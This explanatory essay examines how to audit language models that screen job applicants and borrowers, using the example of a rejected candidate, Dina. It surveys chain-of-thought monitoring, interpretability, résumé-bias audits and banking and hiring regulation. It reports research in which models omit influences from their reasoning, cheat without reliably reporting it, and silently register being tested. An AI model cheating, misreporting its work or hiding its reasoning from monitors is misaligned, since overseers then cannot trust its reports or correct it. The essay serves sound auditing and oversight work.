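The reason given for rejecting Dina, that she lacks experience with the software, needs two checks. The first is whether she does lack it, since the model may have overlooked five years' use listed on her CV. The second is whether the lack of experience led to the rejection. The auditor can add a line about long experience with the software to her file and rerun it many times. If she makes the shortlist hardly more often, her lack of experience did not keep her out, even if she does lack it.

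If the model writes the score before the reason, the reason cannot have caused the score. The model produces the reason as a likely continuation of text that already contains the score. Many newer models write out their working at length, in what is called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought can affect the score because the model calculates each new token from all the text so far. But that text also includes Dina's whole file, so the gap can lower her score without appearing in the chain of thought.

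*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of information that a reader might look for in a chain of thought, including process (the steps the model took or the topics it considered) and influence (why it gave the answer it did). Discrimination law is mostly concerned with influence. A chain of thought could accurately record that the model compared Dina's qualifications with the job description and noticed the missing software, but omit that this gap was the deciding factor.

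### Experiments on written reasoning

Researchers can test whether a model's chain of thought omits an influence on its answer by adding that influence themselves. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and another hid the answer in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

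These figures make a mention much more informative than the lack of one. Suppose the gap affects a model's scores and each chain of thought has an independent 25% chance of mentioning it. An auditor who reads ten of them has a 94% chance of finding at least one mention, so reading them is worthwhile. But an auditor who reads only Dina's will probably find none. The chances also aren't really independent, because a model that omits one kind of influence may omit it every time.

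Both models are now old, and exam questions differ from CVs. Later tests are closer to the employer's use. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes six evaluations, run on 12 models, in which a separate monitor reads the chain of thought but not the final answer. In one, the model has stored information about a user that can influence its recommendations, and the monitor has to detect that influence.

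Incomplete reasoning remains a problem in more capable models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. AISI separately tested models for cheating, which it defines as pursuing a goal by unintended or unauthorised means. Every model in these tests attempted to cheat. The models did not reliably report the cheating when asked, and their chains of thought often did not mention it.

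More encouraging evidence came in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that models were bad at following instructions about what their reasoning should contain. This suggests they would also have trouble hiding things in it. But in November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, and training on text written by other models can both increase models' control over their reasoning. Better initial training also lets a model solve more problems without writing anything down. OpenAI therefore expects chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring models.

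That forecast is based on two indirect measures, which OpenAI calls imperfect. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, the relationship between a model's control over its reasoning and a monitor's success varied with the kind of control and the evaluation. An auditor does not need to settle the forecast, because a model can omit information without having any ability to hide things, and the experiments with hints already show that omissions are common.

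The employer may not have the full chain of thought. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which checked developers' documentation in May 2026, OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning, not the original text. Anthropic offered full text or summaries for some models but by default omitted the reasoning of others. A summary could leave out an influence on the decision even if the full text mentioned it.

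### Tracing a model's intermediate steps

Researchers with access to a model's parameters can look for influences that its text omits, for example by tracing the intermediate steps of a computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a more readable substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used it to graph which internal components affected which others, then tested the graph by altering those components in the original model.

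In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a component for Texas between the question and the answer, Austin. Replacing the activity for Texas with activity for California changed the answer to Sacramento. This experiment tests the mechanism, so it is much better evidence than the model's own claim that it thought of Texas.

Another example shows that a model's explanation of an answer can differ from how it computed that answer. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the size of the sum and another to work out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, it instead described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1.

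An auditor could try to trace Dina's score in the same way, from the dates on her CV through a component for "career gap" to a lower score, but may not succeed. The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and those were much shorter than a job application. A successful trace would also explain only how the model scored one application in one run.

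### Translating internal activity into text

A newer method produces descriptions in ordinary language, which are easier to read. A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, called an activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation into a description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about it.

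The descriptions can reveal facts about a user that the text only implies, such as gender or occupation. In a pre-release test of Claude Opus 4.6, they also helped Anthropic find cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but its output did not show this. The researchers had to confirm such findings by independent methods because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward descriptions that are true or even readable.

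Suppose the description for Dina's file included "a woman returning to work after having a child". This would be good evidence that the model had inferred her sex and the reason for the gap, but not that either had lowered her score. A model can represent a fact without using it in a decision, just as a lender's features can contain information about sex that its scoring formula doesn't use. To test whether either inference affected the score, a researcher would have to suppress the relevant activity in the model, rerun the file many times and see whether her chances changed.

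Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand its models completely. A full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, and safety work needs usable tools now, partly because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Translating activations into text has been easier, and Anthropic uses tools that do this to help monitor its deployed models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

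If the developers' own specialists don't rely mainly on these tools, a court should not accept a translated activation as proof of why an employer rejected someone. The tools are more useful for suggesting what to test. An employer that rents its model would need the developer's help, since all of these methods require access to the model's internals.

### Changing the name on a résumé

Auditors can run paired applications through a language model without this access, and far more cheaply than researchers could once send résumés to employers. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five widely used models score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with randomly assigned signs of sex and race. The models scored women higher than men with similar experience, education and skills, but scored black men lower than comparable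 candidates. The researchers estimated that if employers hired candidates who scored above a cutoff, these biases could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

A small audit would not detect gaps of this size. If about half the candidates pass the cutoff, an auditor needs about 4,800 independent candidates in each group to estimate the difference between two groups with a 95% margin of error of 2 percentage points. Using the same résumés for both groups can reduce this number. Either way, an auditor can run thousands of résumés through a language model in hours.

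The direction of the bias can depend on the task. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) added realistic details to a hiring task, such as a company description and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Differences in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points, consistently favouring black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

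An employer therefore cannot rely on an audit of the same model with someone else's instructions, or assume that an instruction to be fair will work. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) found that language models recommended refusing black applicants more often than otherwise identical white ones. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals. Karvonen and Marks found that such instructions worked in simple hiring tests but failed when the tests included the realistic details.

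Removing names would not be enough either. In the same experiments, the models inferred race from subtler clues such as college affiliations. The behavioural test detected the resulting bias, which did not appear in the models' chains of thought. Karvonen and Marks then identified internal activity associated with race and sex and neutralised it, which reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every scenario and usually below 1. This is probably the best use of internal analysis for an employer, because the employer can check whether it worked by repeating the test with paired applications.

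In Dina's case, the auditor could compare files with her name and a man's name, then repeat the comparison with and without the career gap. If the name makes no difference but the gap does, the gap may be a proxy for sex, as part-time work was at the lender. The auditor would need shortlisting rates for real applicants to find out.

### How bank regulators treat language models

The April 2026 guidance on model risk, SR 26-2, excludes generative AI (systems that produce content) and agentic AI (systems that take actions) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A column in American Banker criticizes this for leaving bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a company blog post, points to the next sentence of the guidance, under which a bank's own risk management should guide its controls for anything the guidance does not cover. The guidance therefore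 does not cover a language model that assesses borrowers, but the bank using it still has to decide how to control it.

When the OCC (2026) announced the guidance, it said the agencies would soon issue a request for information about model risk, including banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The request would ask the public for evidence and create no duties. As of 9 July, it was still planned, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

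On 4 November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) gave the agency's examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI, which the US government now officially calls "super intelligence". The framework covers credit decisions and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. The OCC suggests that banks classify a system's risk by the possible consequences, how much authority it has and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based program that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

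A model that summarises loan files could affect lending decisions even when a loan officer makes them. If the officer reads only the summary, an omission could decide the case, so the model may not be low-risk. An auditor should compare a sample of summaries with the original files.

*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the framework sets no enforceable standards. Banks may adapt their validation to outputs that vary and to outside models that change continuously. Their legal duties stay the same, although a system's opacity may make its outcomes harder to explain.

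A lender that refuses credit on a language model's advice must still give the applicant the principal reasons. Regulation B treats any method of assessing applicants as "judgmental" unless it is a statistically sound scoring system, and the official commentary requires the reasons for a judgmental decision to relate to factors that the person making the decision actually reviewed. This requirement is hard to apply if a language model assessed the applicant and no person reviewed the file. However the requirement is read, copying the model's stated reason into the notice would be risky, because the experiments show that such a reason can omit what drove the result.

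### Hiring rules

Dina has no comparable right in the United States, where federal law does not generally entitle rejected job applicants to reasons. New York City's law on hiring tools covers tools that issue a score, classification or recommendation and substantially assist or replace human judgement. The model's ranking would probably count as one of these outputs, so the employer would need an annual bias audit. A model that only wrote summaries might fall outside the law, even if its summaries affected who got an interview.

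In the EU, Dina could argue that the employer made an automated decision about her, because the recruiter never opened the files of candidates below the cutoff. If so, the GDPR would entitle her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The model's remark about accounting software would not be enough unless the employer could show that it accurately described how the decision was made.

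Under Article 25 of the AI Act, which the Omnibus postponed to December 2027, an employer that uses a general-purpose system to rank job candidates can become the provider of a high-risk system. The employer might then have to document the system's accuracy and limitations, even if it only wrote a page of instructions for a rented model and has never seen the model's parameters.
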